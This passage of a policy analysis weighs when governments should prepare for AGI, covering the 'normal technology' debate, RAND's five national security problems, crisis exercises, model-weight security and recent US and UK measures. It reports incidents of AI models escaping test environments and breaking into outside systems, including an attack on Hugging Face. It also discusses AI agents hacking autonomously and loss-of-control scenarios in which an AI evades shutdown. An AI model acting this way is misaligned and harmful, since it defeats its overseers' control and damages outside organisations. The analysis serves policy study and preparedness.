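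The strongest version of the argument is for starting now on measures that take years to build and can be abandoned with little loss. It holds if the probability of AGI within the planning period is at least perhaps 10 to 20%, assuming the chance of warning is no better than even. Most of the forecasts described earlier are at least that high. Measures with other benefits are justified at lower probabilities. If a measure repays half its cost whether or not AGI comes, the required probability in the model's middle case falls from 18% to about 9%. If it repays all of its cost, it is justified whatever the forecasts are. A proposal called radical optionality applies similar reasoning to the powers and expertise of governments.

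Binding restrictions on AI companies need stronger justification, because they can do harm if they come too early. Legislators can avoid much of that harm by writing a rule now that takes effect only when AI shows a specified capability. Such a rule works only if someone tests for the capability and detects it in time.

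## Does the case for preparing depend on AGI being a clear line?

The model that compares preparing with waiting treats AGI as an event that either happens or does not. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, deny that there will be such an event. If they are right, a government that estimates the probability of AGI by 2035 is forecasting something that nobody could recognise at the time and that would have no sudden effects.

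### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, because people and organisations have to change before they can get much out of a new technology. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" does not mean unimportant.

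Electricity is their main precedent. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened the first central generating station, electric power had little visible effect on productivity. Factory owners who installed it gained little until they rebuilt their factories around production lines, which also meant hiring and training workers differently.

Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Epic, which makes software for hospitals, developed an AI tool to predict sepsis that seemed accurate in internal tests. But one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so it was partly predicting diagnoses that doctors had already made. In real hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. A hospital that has seen a tool fail this way has good reason to test the next one for longer, however capable its model is.

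In *AGI is not a milestone*, a newsletter follow-up to *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project had a clear goal because an explosion leaves no doubt that a bomb works and the bomb changed world politics at once. They expect that AGI will neither be unmistakable when it arrives nor change world politics at once.

Narayanan and Kapoor think every definition of AGI has problems. If the definition relies on test scores, developers will build systems that pass the tests but aren't much use elsewhere. If it requires humanlike understanding, nobody knows how to test a machine for it. OpenAI's definition concerns economically valuable work, so whether a system meets it depends on the world as well as on the system. An AI's ability to outperform a medical researcher, for example, depends partly on whether society lets it run experiments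 on people. Nobody could confirm that a system was AGI in this sense until long after its release. A company may have commercial reasons to announce AGI, but Narayanan and Kapoor say the announcement would give policymakers no reason to act.

They are probably right about the announcement, but a change can matter without having a date. Nobody can name the year Britain became an industrial country, yet Parliament's wait until 1833 to appoint factory inspectors affected children in textile mills.

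### What slow adoption implies about warning

Narayanan and Kapoor would not use a probability of AGI to inform policy. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and a poker player can calculate odds from the rules of the game. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither a record of similar events nor a precise model, so their estimates are personal judgements, which often differ by orders of magnitude.

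That is a fair criticism of the numbers, but a government that refuses to use them still has to choose whether to prepare. If it decides not to, it is acting as though the risk were below some level, even if it never names that level. Narayanan and Kapoor also describe their own forecast as the median outcome, without saying how likely the faster ones are. Faster outcomes could still be quite likely under a median forecast, and they are the main reason to prepare early.

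This argument fits the model of preparing against waiting, because slow adoption is a form of warning. If firms take fifteen years to hand accounting over to AI, a government that does nothing until the first accountants lose work still has time to act. With the model's illustrative costs, a 90% chance of usable warning raises the probability needed to justify acting early to 53%. Waiting may well be reasonable, then, for most economic effects.

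Narayanan and Kapoor accept in a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that deliberate misuse is different from job losses. A criminal who wants to break into a hospital's network does not have to retrain a workforce or satisfy a regulator first. If the chance of usable warning is only 20%, preparing is justified under the same model at a probability of 12%. Early preparation is therefore much easier to justify against misuse than against job losses, and the difference between the two figures comes from Narayanan and Kapoor's own account of how AI spreads.

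### When an intervention is extraordinary

The disagreement about misuse is mostly over what the preparation should be. The May 2026 essay distinguishes ordinary policy from "extraordinary" intervention, which has three marks:

- It is precautionary, restricting activity because of harms that people anticipate and not harms that have occurred.
- It burdens parties who are not directly responsible for the harm, as when a rule aimed at terrorists falls on AI developers.
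- It bypasses the normal processes of government, for example through an emergency declaration or an executive order.

An intervention can have one, two or all three of these marks, and the more it has, the stronger the justification it needs. Kapoor and Narayanan regard voluntary tests of models before release as fairly mild, and think they could give defenders time to prepare. They call export controls on chips a modest intervention. A licensing system for model releases would be much further along the scale. If Congress created it through an ordinary law, it would lack the third mark but still have the other two.

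This test is useful because it separates objections that people often treat as one. Someone who dislikes rule by executive order may not object to precaution, and a better procedure would satisfy them. The second mark is the weakest of the three. Governments routinely burden people who have done nothing wrong when they control access to a hazard. For example, a farmer who buys explosives to clear tree stumps needs a permit because of what other buyers might do.

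### Nonproliferation and resilience

Kapoor and Narayanan mainly argue against nonproliferation, which means limiting who can obtain a dangerous capability. Nuclear nonproliferation has taken a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. To the extent it has been enforceable, that is because a bomb is hard to build without enriched uranium. They see no similar physical bottleneck for AI. The main techniques are widely known, and capabilities initially limited to the leading companies become publicly available within a few months.

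They call nonproliferation brittle because it depends on a single barrier. If someone found a much cheaper way to train models, or stole the weights of a powerful one, the barrier would fail for everyone at once, and a government that had relied on it would have few other defences. To maintain the barrier as training costs fell, the government would also have to restrict more and more, perhaps starting with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and then paid access to models on company servers.

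Encryption is one of their precedents. The US government restricted exports of encryption software, proposed a way for the state to get into private messages, and criminally investigated a programmer who had released such software. Court rulings and executive action eventually undid the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. The example favours their side because encryption is mainly defensive, whereas AI that finds flaws in software helps whoever uses it first.

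Their alternative is resilience, society's capacity to withstand harm, adapt to it and recover. In cyber-security, this would mean using AI to find weaknesses in schools, hospitals and power grids, and paying outside experts who report flaws. Against biological attacks, it would mean screening orders for synthetic biology products and tracking dangerous materials. These measures also work against attackers who don't use AI.

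Kapoor and Narayanan point out that software tools have been better than people at detecting vulnerabilities for years. Anyone could download the tools, and defenders benefited more because they had deeper access to their own systems. But detecting a flaw is only one step in an attack, and a person still had to do much of the rest. In July 2026 two of OpenAI's models carried out a whole attack themselves. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026), they escaped from a closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face reported the attack to the FBI without knowing who or what was behind it.

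Hugging Face's defence is better evidence for resilience. The technology newsletter Platformer reported that the company could not use frontier models from OpenAI or Anthropic against the attackers and turned to Chinese models instead. Frustration over this led Nvidia to launch an alliance of more than 40 organisations to share open security tools. Limits on access to powerful models can therefore leave a victim less well equipped than its attacker, as Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted.

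Delay and resilience are also less opposed than the argument implies. Suppose hospitals need nine months to fix the flaws that a new model can find, and freely available models catch up with it in four. Withholding the model from the public for those four months, while giving it to the hospitals' security teams, would cover nearly half the time the hospitals need. If nobody uses the time to fix anything, the delay achieves very little. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricted access might help in the short run, but they object to relying on it.

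The greatest weakness of resilience is political, as Kapoor and Narayanan admit. A president can restrict a handful of companies without anyone's help, but resilience needs Congress to fund it, agencies to cooperate and thousands of organisations to improve their defences. The US government has a poor record on all of this, so a restriction that fails after six months may still protect more people than a resilience programme that never gets funded. By May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan had seen no concrete federal action even on transparency and audits, which both sides of the debate support.

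### Thompson's reply and the uneven frontier

The May 2026 essay answered Derek Thompson, a journalist who accepts the economic half of the "normal technology" view. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) praised the original essay as among the wisest writing on AI and found that average growth and low unemployment fitted it well.

Thompson disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about risk. All general-purpose technologies bring dangers that are hard to foresee, but AI develops abilities in training that even its developers did not expect. On this view, AI can affect jobs as a normal technology would and still pose abnormal dangers, which justify what Thompson calls "extraordinary regulations" to keep some products off the market. Kapoor and Narayanan complain that Thompson does not say what the regulations would be.

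Unexpected abilities are a strong reason to examine a model before anyone can use it. They give less support to deciding in advance what to ban, because a list of forbidden capabilities will omit the ones nobody foresaw. They also support investing in resilience, since a hospital with good backups can recover even from a kind of attack no one had thought of.

Another reply is that an AI system does not have to be good at everything to be dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the unevenness of AI's abilities is a reason to doubt that AGI is a meaningful line. But OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems in July 2026, months before newer ones fell short on Epoch AI's routine research tasks. A government that waited for AGI before preparing for AI-run cyberattacks would have been too late. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves wrote in 2025 that AI would probably have transformative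 effects long before it matched people in every respect.

The attack also complicates one of their central distinctions, between capability, which belongs to the system, and power, which depends on the access people give it. They argue that loss of control is avoidable because people can withhold power from a very capable system. But OpenAI had confined its models, and the models still gained access that nobody had given them. The Foundation for American Innovation's phrase "normal accident", meaning the kind of failure that complex systems tend to produce, suggests a more reassuring interpretation, that OpenAI had built a poor enclosure and can build a better one. Either way, withholding power takes continuing work, which gets harder as models get better at finding ways out.

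### What both sides agreed on in 2025

In July 2025 several researchers with opposing views spent two days at a workshop looking for predictions about the next few years on which they strongly disagreed, but found none. That November, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) listed eleven points of agreement. Kokotajlo and Lifland of *AI 2027* also co-wrote it.

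The essay defines "strong AGI" as systems that learn, adapt, work alone and coordinate at least as well as the best humans, and that can do virtually everything people can, faster and more cheaply. This standard is far more demanding than doing most cognitive work at a human level. Both sides agreed that AI would be a normal technology until strong AGI existed, and that if anyone developed and deployed strong AGI within the next decade, the world would not be normal at all.

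So Narayanan and Kapoor accept that there is a point beyond which their framework fails. They doubt that a laboratory could reach that point by building larger models, because they think a system beyond it would have to learn from the real world, at the real world's pace. The *AI 2027* group expected a sudden acceleration once AI could do AI research. After *AI 2027* came out, the group's median dates for strong AGI moved two to four years later, to 2030, 2033 and 2035.

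Most of the joint predictions run to 2027 or later, so the evidence of late 2026 is only partial:

| Joint prediction | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI may match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 | On course: the best score on FrontierMath rose from 40% to 94% in about nine months |
| AI may still fail at simple everyday tasks in 2029 | Holding: leading models still make basic mistakes in routine office work |
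| Before strong AGI, AI will be mostly a tool, unable to work alone for long | Doubtful: agents now complete software tasks that take people hours |
| AI will not independently discover new science by early 2029 | Already wrong for mathematics |
| AI will remain misaligned, often in ways that tests miss | Supported by the attack on Hugging Face |

The failed prediction about science deserves the most attention because both sides made it, including the side that had published one of the most aggressive scenarios in print. The prediction was too cautious, since AI's mathematical results of 2026 came more than two years before the date in the essay. People had posed the problems, so there is some room to argue about whether AI produced the results "independently".

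The rest of the agreement concerned policy. Both groups wanted independent audits of frontier developers, protection for whistleblowers, technical experts in government and a ban on giving current AI autonomous control of critical systems. They also agreed that rapid progress out of public view would be dangerous and that governments should watch for it. None of this depends on when or whether AGI arrives, so a government could adopt all of it without first deciding which group is right.

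They remain far apart on what to do about superintelligence. In 2026 the *AI 2027* team published *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which, as Rodriguez and Cox describe it, the United States and China make a verified deal to ban runaway intelligence explosions and postpone superintelligence to 2040. The Astral Codex Ten post *Introducing Plan A* lists joint control over the supply of new chips among the deal's terms. Such a deal would be nonproliferation on a very large scale. It would be precautionary and would burden many people who had done no harm, though a ratified treaty would at least not bypass normal government.

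### How the "normal" view has changed

Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems that then do the same, is the possibility that most threatens Narayanan and Kapoor's position. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, replied to their original essay with *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicted that such a loop would begin within two to ten years and produce models able to overcome the obstacles on which the "normal" argument relies.

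Narayanan and Kapoor never ruled this out. In 2025 they called for early warning of self-improvement, and noted that definitions of AGI would not provide that warning, because a system could count as AGI without being able to improve itself, or the reverse. They thought automated research would more likely increase gradually, and that data, computing power and researchers' attachment to fashionable ideas would all limit the pace.

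By 2026 the exception had become much more prominent. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk at a machine learning conference in July, Narayanan (2026) said the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one from self-improvement. Narayanan still denied that any laboratory achievement could suddenly put everyone out of work.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan went further in November when they announced a new research organisation in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They now say adapting to AI will take "dramatic institutional change" and criticise people who treat existing institutions as fixed. They also plan to measure progress towards self-improvement directly by giving AI agents open-ended research tasks. In the first round, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers.

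This is more a change of emphasis than a retreat, because their main prediction, that human organisations will set the pace of change, is the same as in 2025. The framework applies only until self-improvement begins, which gives governments something specific to watch for. But it gives them no protection if self-improvement begins next year, and one round of rejected papers does not show how good the next models will be.

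### Which preparations need a line

Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism is a good reason to restate the first premise of the argument for preparing so that it doesn't refer to AGI. The restated premise is that there is a non-negligible chance that some AI capability with large consequences will arrive in time to matter, and that governments should consider each such capability separately. The other three premises still apply.

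Much of the preparation for AGI doesn't depend on a clear line. Hospitals can repair their software, governments can hire people who understand AI, and regulators can collect accident reports without anyone deciding what counts as AGI. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor call measures like these "no regret" policies because they help however AI develops. Workforce policy doesn't depend on a clear line either if it responds to observed effects, as Sarma and colleagues advise.

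Rules that take effect only at a certain level of danger do need a line, but AGI would be a bad one because it is too hard to observe and the danger may come before it. A better line is an ability that testers can check for, such as breaking into a well-defended network without human help. But nobody can draw a line at an ability they haven't imagined, so testing has to cover more than the abilities named in the rules.

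Self-improvement needs its own line, because its effects might follow too quickly for a government to wait for them before acting. *Plan A* depends completely on such a line, since two rival states cannot ban a runaway intelligence explosion unless they agree on what would count as its start.

One of Narayanan and Kapoor's own recommendations also depends on such a line. They favour open-weight models, which spread power and help defenders, but concede that open weights could make a superintelligence harder to control. They advise governments to proceed cautiously and be ready to change course. A government can stop the next release if tests show that self-improvement is close, but it cannot recall models people have already downloaded. The warning would therefore have to come before anyone released a model that was dangerous to share.

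## What does the possibility of AGI change for national security?

Armed forces routinely plan for wars that may never happen, so uncertainty about AGI is no reason for them to ignore it. To plan for it, they need to know which dangers to expect. Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND listed five in February 2025. A month later, Mitre presented the list to a US Senate subcommittee on cybersecurity in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025).

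Mitre describes AGI as human-level or superhuman intelligence "across a wide variety of cognitive tasks", which is a lower bar than matching humans at most economically valuable cognitive work. Most of the five problems could arise even if no AI met this definition.

### The five problems

A "wonder weapon" would give a decisive advantage to the first state that had one. Mitre's example is AI so good at breaking into enemy networks that one strike would leave the enemy unable to retaliate with a cyberattack. Such a system could be narrow, since it would only have to be good at hacking. But it would have to work almost everywhere at once, and its owners would have to be sure of that beforehand. Even if the strike disabled the enemy's networks, the enemy might still have missiles.

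Past cyberattacks have rarely had effects on that scale. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, gives three reasons: attackers struggle to predict the results, work under complicated secrecy rules and have too few experts. Sulmeyer expects AI agents to help mainly with the shortage of experts. The agents are becoming more skilled. Just Security, a US online forum on law and security, cites tests by the security firm Irregular in which the best models scored near zero on expert-level hacking challenges until mid-2025 and 60% by late autumn. Their growing skill makes large cyberattack campaigns more likely, but it does less to assure a general that a first strike would succeed.

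Systemic shifts in power would come more slowly. Mitre notes that in military history, adopting a technology well has mattered more than inventing it first. AI could make it harder for forces to hide, affect whether a few precise weapons beat many cheap ones, and change how centralized command is. None of this requires AGI, since software that finds camouflaged vehicles in satellite images is useful to an army even if it can do nothing else.

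The evidence from 2026 is more about the adoption of military AI than its results. In May, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their systems on classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* on military AI. The Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'* reports that Pentagon policy also calls for department-wide access to models such as Google's Gemini. Agreements like these do not show that the balance of power has shifted.

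Mitre's third problem is that AI could act as a "malicious mentor", explaining to non-experts how to make dangerous weapons, including computer viruses. For hacking, this has largely happened. RAND first gave people chatbots from August 2025 and up to eight hours to break into test systems. The chatbots made no statistically significant difference, and almost nobody solved the harder challenges. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) then tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on the same challenges, using models available to the public in April 2026. Claude Code solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and a person stepped in only when a process got stuck.

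The agent does the work itself, so "mentor" is too weak a word. However, nobody was defending the test systems, and defenders can use AI too. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) still predicts that advances in AI will favour attackers in the near term.

Biological weapons are harder to judge. Mitre points out that knowing how to build a weapon of mass destruction is not enough, because someone still has to do the laboratory work. In *Infinite Potential*, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) asked 119 officials and experts to respond to an imaginary pandemic caused by an AI-generated virus. Participants' top priority was better systems for detecting outbreaks. The scenario is not evidence that AI can help make such a virus, because it assumed so from the start.

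An AI might also become an independent actor. Mitre imagines one that can "break out of the box", operate across the internet and resist attempts to turn it off. CAPSS (2026), an Indian defence think tank, describes three incidents that Anthropic reported in July 2026 after reviewing 141,006 test runs. Claude models reached the live internet from another company's test environment and entered the working systems of three outside organisations. According to Anthropic, the models treated the real systems as part of the exercise. If each incident was a single run, then at the same rate, a million similar runs would produce about 21 incidents.

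Neither these incidents nor the attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face required AGI. The models only needed to be good at hacking and able to continue without instructions. Mitre's extreme case requires much more, because the AI would have to find computing power, keep itself running and evade people searching for it. Some officials take that possibility seriously. *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance humans* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports a survey in which dozens of current and former officials put the chance of humans losing control of AI at 10% or more.

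Instability, the last problem on Mitre's list, can arise merely from a belief that a rival is about to gain a new capability. A state that expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage next year has a reason to act before then, even if the rival's programme is failing. Official language can encourage such beliefs. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a June directive on AI in national security, promises "a decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries".

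### How a plan for one problem can worsen another

Progress on one of these problems can make another worse, as Mitre stressed in a talk summarised in NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025). If the US government decided that the main danger was China getting a wonder weapon first, it would speed up American AI development. That would leave less time to test whether new models stayed under control, and might convince China that it had to act soon. If the government worried most about non-experts, it would restrict access to powerful models, which might also delay access for allies and hospitals.

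The June directive contains a conflict of this kind. It requires agencies to prevent companies from disabling or altering AI systems the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. This protects soldiers from losing a system because its supplier objects to a particular war. But if the model began acting outside its instructions, the company that understood it best could not shut it down until the government agreed. The directive also requires systems to be controllable, so the military could solve the problem by having its own means of shutting them down and training people to use it.

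Rapid adoption also gives an enemy more to attack. In an exercise described in CSIS's *Red Kraken*, an AI agent playing China disrupted the contractors who carry supplies for the US military. When the American side kept defending a broad range of systems, the agent switched to attacking undefended AI software that planned deliveries, and corrupted the data the software used to make decisions. An army that still planned deliveries by hand would be slower but would not have this weakness.

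The best policy also depends on how AI develops. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, reports on a March 2025 workshop with the Canadian government that considered five possible futures for 2030. If AI progress stalled, governments should promote adoption and strengthen their cyber defences. If superintelligence was possible but nobody could control it, they should cooperate to prevent anyone from building it. That cooperation would be hard to arrange for a government that had spent the years before 2030 racing its rivals.

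*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States try to avoid these conflicts by becoming more resilient and keeping its options open, rather than racing towards AGI or slowing it down. This is sensible for a government that doesn't know which problem it will face, although some ways of countering an enemy's AI could still alarm that enemy.

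### RAND's crisis exercises

RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI studies these choices by simulating crises, and has run hundreds of these simulations. A typical one lasts two hours and requires no preparation. Between 10 and 16 people play the senior officials who advise the US president, in a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future. An expert briefs them and they recommend a response. The crisis then changes, usually for the worse, and they decide again. Note-takers record what the participants disagreed about, what they needed to know and what they wished the government already had.

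*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, investigators establish that the attackers are AI agents that no one controls. The agents are spreading around the world and taking over factories.

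The participants' responses depended on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prevent further Chinese action around Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help to lock down networks before it spread. Doing both would be very difficult, so participants wanted a way to identify the attacker quickly. But according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, the US government has no systematic way to tell whether a cyberattack used new AI capabilities.

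Some measures made sense no matter who was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. Participants also wanted backup systems, communications that an AI could not have infiltrated, and a way to shut down only selected machines. They thought the government had neither the capabilities nor a plan for using them.

These findings are better evidence that plans are missing than that a rogue AI is likely, because the designers wrote the rogue AI into the scenario. Only 17 of the 50 participants were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts. Still, the exercise could show that nobody has a list of which systems to unplug first, even if its rogue AI was unrealistic.

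*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots, in which China starts a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months, and then an American company says it has reached AGI and asks for government support. Participants first needed to know whether the technical claims were true. Those who thought being first would bring a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing normal government procedures. Those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China.

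RAND has also run table-top exercises in Europe. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on sessions with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. The officials had to respond to criminals using a fictional government-backed model for cyberattacks, a crisis that doesn't require AGI.

### A million programmers at the touch of a button

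Mitre asked the senators what the government would do if a leading AI company announced that its next model could provide the equivalent of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1% of human programmers. A system that could only program would not be AGI, but it could still upset the balance between attackers and defenders in cyberspace.

If a company claimed to have built AGI, the government would first have to find out whether the claim was true. It would also need to know how many copies of the model the company could run. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 meeting in the US Capitol at which one speaker defined AGI as millions of programmers "limited not by their speed or ability, but solely by compute". A company with only enough computing power for 10,000 copies would fall far short of that number.

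Then the government would have to decide who could use the model. One obvious use would be to repair insecure software before anyone else had a similar model to attack it with. A million programmers could write repairs very quickly, but someone would still have to test each repair at a water plant and find a safe time to install it.

Someone in government would also need the authority to deal with the company. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that the White House launched a Super Intelligence Force in October 2026 to carry out an accord with six leading AI developers. But the force has no statutory authority, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026), so it would have to rely on the company's cooperation or another agency's powers.

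Official deadlines and early programmes give a rough idea of how long the other preparations take:

| Needed on the day of the announcement | A guide to how long it takes |
|---|---|
| A method for testing the claim | The Pentagon has 18 months to write a standard way of assessing its AI models, and about two years to assess the major ones |
| Secure computers on which the government can run the model | 90 days for a plan, plus the time to build them |
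| Security partnerships with AI companies | 120 days to develop them |
| Repairs to vulnerable government software | Some months for two British pilots covering 18 departments |
| A plan for harmful AI agents | Britain began in October 2026 and expects to continue for months |

Politicians set most of these deadlines, so the real lead times may be longer. Suppose other developers would match the model within six months of its announcement. To be ready by then, a government that needed 18 months to build up its testing would have to start a year before the announcement. At that point, it could not know that an announcement was coming.

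### Why companies must secure model weights beforehand

A company with such a model would be an obvious target for theft. A thief would want the model's weights, which would let them run it without paying to train it. Redesigning a data centre and vetting its staff can take years, but a thief can copy the weights in hours or days, and improving security afterwards would not undo the theft.

A company also can't monitor how a stolen copy of its model is used. CNAS points out that Anthropic discovered Chinese attackers using Claude Code against 30 companies and government agencies only because they were doing it on Anthropic's own platform. A thief running the model on private computers could remove its safeguards. Running a million copies would still take a great deal of computing power, but a few hundred copies working as skilled hackers could do serious damage.

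RAND defines five security levels for model weights. Each describes the attackers that a developer could probably stop:

1. Amateurs.
2. Professional hackers looking for easy opportunities.
3. Criminal syndicates and insiders.
4. The most capable hacking organisations, such as state intelligence agencies, in their standard operations.
5. The same kind of organisation when the theft is one of its top priorities.

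A model equivalent to a million programmers would probably be a top priority for a rival state, so it would need level 5. Few companies could reach that level alone. The June directive tells agencies to offer willing companies intelligence about threats, help with vetting staff, and joint research that the private sector could not do by itself. Section 6601 of the US defence act for fiscal 2026 also requires the National Security Agency to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft and sabotage by other states, as the legal publication Lawfare explains.

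Securing the weights does not prevent copying by distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's answers without needing its weights. The directive covers distillation as well.

### The Pentagon's steering committee

The same defence act created the main US body for thinking about AGI. Mike Rounds, who chaired the hearing where Mitre testified, proposed it in a July 2025 bill as the "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" (U.S. Senate, 2025). Congress had renamed it the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by the time the act became law in December.

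*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), whose text appears in AGORA, required the Pentagon to set up the committee by April 1, 2026, under the deputy secretary of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Its tasks include forecasting the technologies that could lead to AGI, assessing whether adversaries are pursuing it, and planning how humans could override advanced systems. The committee must meet at least every three months and report to Congress by January 31, 2027, with an unclassified version for the public. It ends on December 31, 2027.

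Congress did not define AGI, so the committee can choose a convenient definition. Whatever it chooses, it still has work to do, because its policy must cover any AI more advanced than existing systems.

The committee's resources are a greater concern. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, note that it has no dedicated staff or budget and may meet only three or four times before its report is due. Its members are senior enough to change policy but have little time to work on it. As of June 30, 2026, nothing public showed whether the Pentagon had set up the committee or held a meeting, and the law does not require it to announce either. Senator Jim Banks had already sent suggestions in March, including a study of how someone might sabotage frontier models, according to Axios' *Senator pitches Chinese AI questions in Hegseth letter* (2026).

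### The June directive and Britain's October measures

The June 2026 directive does not mention AGI. President Trump signed it on June 5 to replace a Biden-era memorandum, and Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes it as a shift from careful governance to rapid adoption. Officials had 90 days to update the policy on autonomous weapons and to plan secure computing facilities, including a range for testing military AI. They had 120 days, until October 3, to speed up the purchase of advanced models, write standard testing methods and begin creating a reserve of outside AI experts.

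Models may enter military use before there is an agreed way to assess them. The directive gave the Pentagon 120 days to change its procurement so that it could bring in new models quickly, but under the defence act the standard assessment framework is not due until June 2027. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) raises a separate objection, that the directive offers only "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy.

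Britain has put more emphasis on what happens when AI agents go wrong. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan (2026), the British AI minister, told Parliament on October 12, 2026 that officials were planning how the government should respond when agents cause serious harm. Narayan called these "first steps", so the capability is not yet finished. The government is also considering whether essential services should report near misses. These reports could provide useful warning, because if an agent almost shut down a power station, the company that ran it might otherwise be the only one to know.

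Elsewhere in the programme, two pilots have used AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in government software, and the government is extending the work. Britain's AI Security Institute, which has more than 100 technical specialists, is testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and still has access to the most powerful models before their release. Its staff could therefore examine a company's claim to have a million AI programmers.

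### Which measures depend on AGI

Several national security measures would be worth having even if AI stopped improving today. Britain's software repairs are clearly among them, since anyone who can install Claude Code can already attack unrepaired systems. Plans for incidents involving AI agents would also be worthwhile, because such incidents have already happened. So would protecting model weights, though the highest security level is justified mainly if future models will be much more powerful than present ones. Most of the June directive would still apply, because it concerns systems that the military is already buying.

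Official language is a poor guide to what a measure does. Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026) reports that the Pentagon made the change in November 2026 but said the office's mission had not changed. In Britain, the minister Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, spoke of crossing "the threshold into the age of super intelligence" on the day he announced measures against agents that already exist.

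RAND's exercises are based partly on expected progress in AI, although many of the backup systems and plans that participants wanted would also help against an ordinary cyberattack. The steering committee depends most on that expectation, because its main task is to prepare for systems that nobody has built. Yet Congress gave the committee no money of its own and scheduled it to close in December 2027, more than two years before the start of the period in which RAND Europe considers AGI plausible.

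## How does the expectation of AGI affect relations between states?

The belief that a rival is about to pull ahead in AGI is enough to cause instability, one of the five security problems that Mitre described to the Senate. A government can therefore start a crisis over AGI even if it is wrong about the technology.

### When belief is enough

Suppose a state expects to lose 100 units if a rival gains a decisive lead in AI, and 20 units if it stops the rival. If it does nothing, its expected loss is 100 times the probability of such a lead, so it expects to lose less by acting once it thinks that probability is above 20%. The decision depends on the state's own estimate, not on whether AGI is feasible. A false intelligence report, if believed, would give a government as much reason to act as a true one.

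Leaders have considered preventive attacks before. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) recall in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the United States seriously thought about crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Even Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, once proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. Neither attack took place.

RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, commissioned a set of papers on these dangers, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). In one of them, Karl Mueller describes three ways to avert a preventive attack: make it less likely to succeed, threaten to retaliate, or make peace more attractive. Each would raise the threshold in the example:

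| What the rival does | Probability of a decisive lead needed to justify attacking it |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% |
| Protects its data centres, so that an attack works only half the time | 40% |
| Threatens retaliation that would cost the attacker 30 | 50% |
| Promises to share the benefits, cutting the loss from 100 to 40 | 50% |

Retaliation is hard to rely on because sabotage can be covert. If the attacker thinks the victim has only a one in three chance of identifying it, its expected loss from retaliation falls from 30 to 10, and the threshold falls from 50% to 30%.

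The loss of 100 may also be exaggerated for a state with nuclear weapons. James Fearon argues in the same collection that AGI could not give anyone high confidence of destroying a well-organised nuclear force in a first strike. Nobody could rehearse such an attack under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move its launchers at random or smuggle a bomb in by sea. Even a very rich and well-armed state could not safely invade a country that might still have a few missiles.

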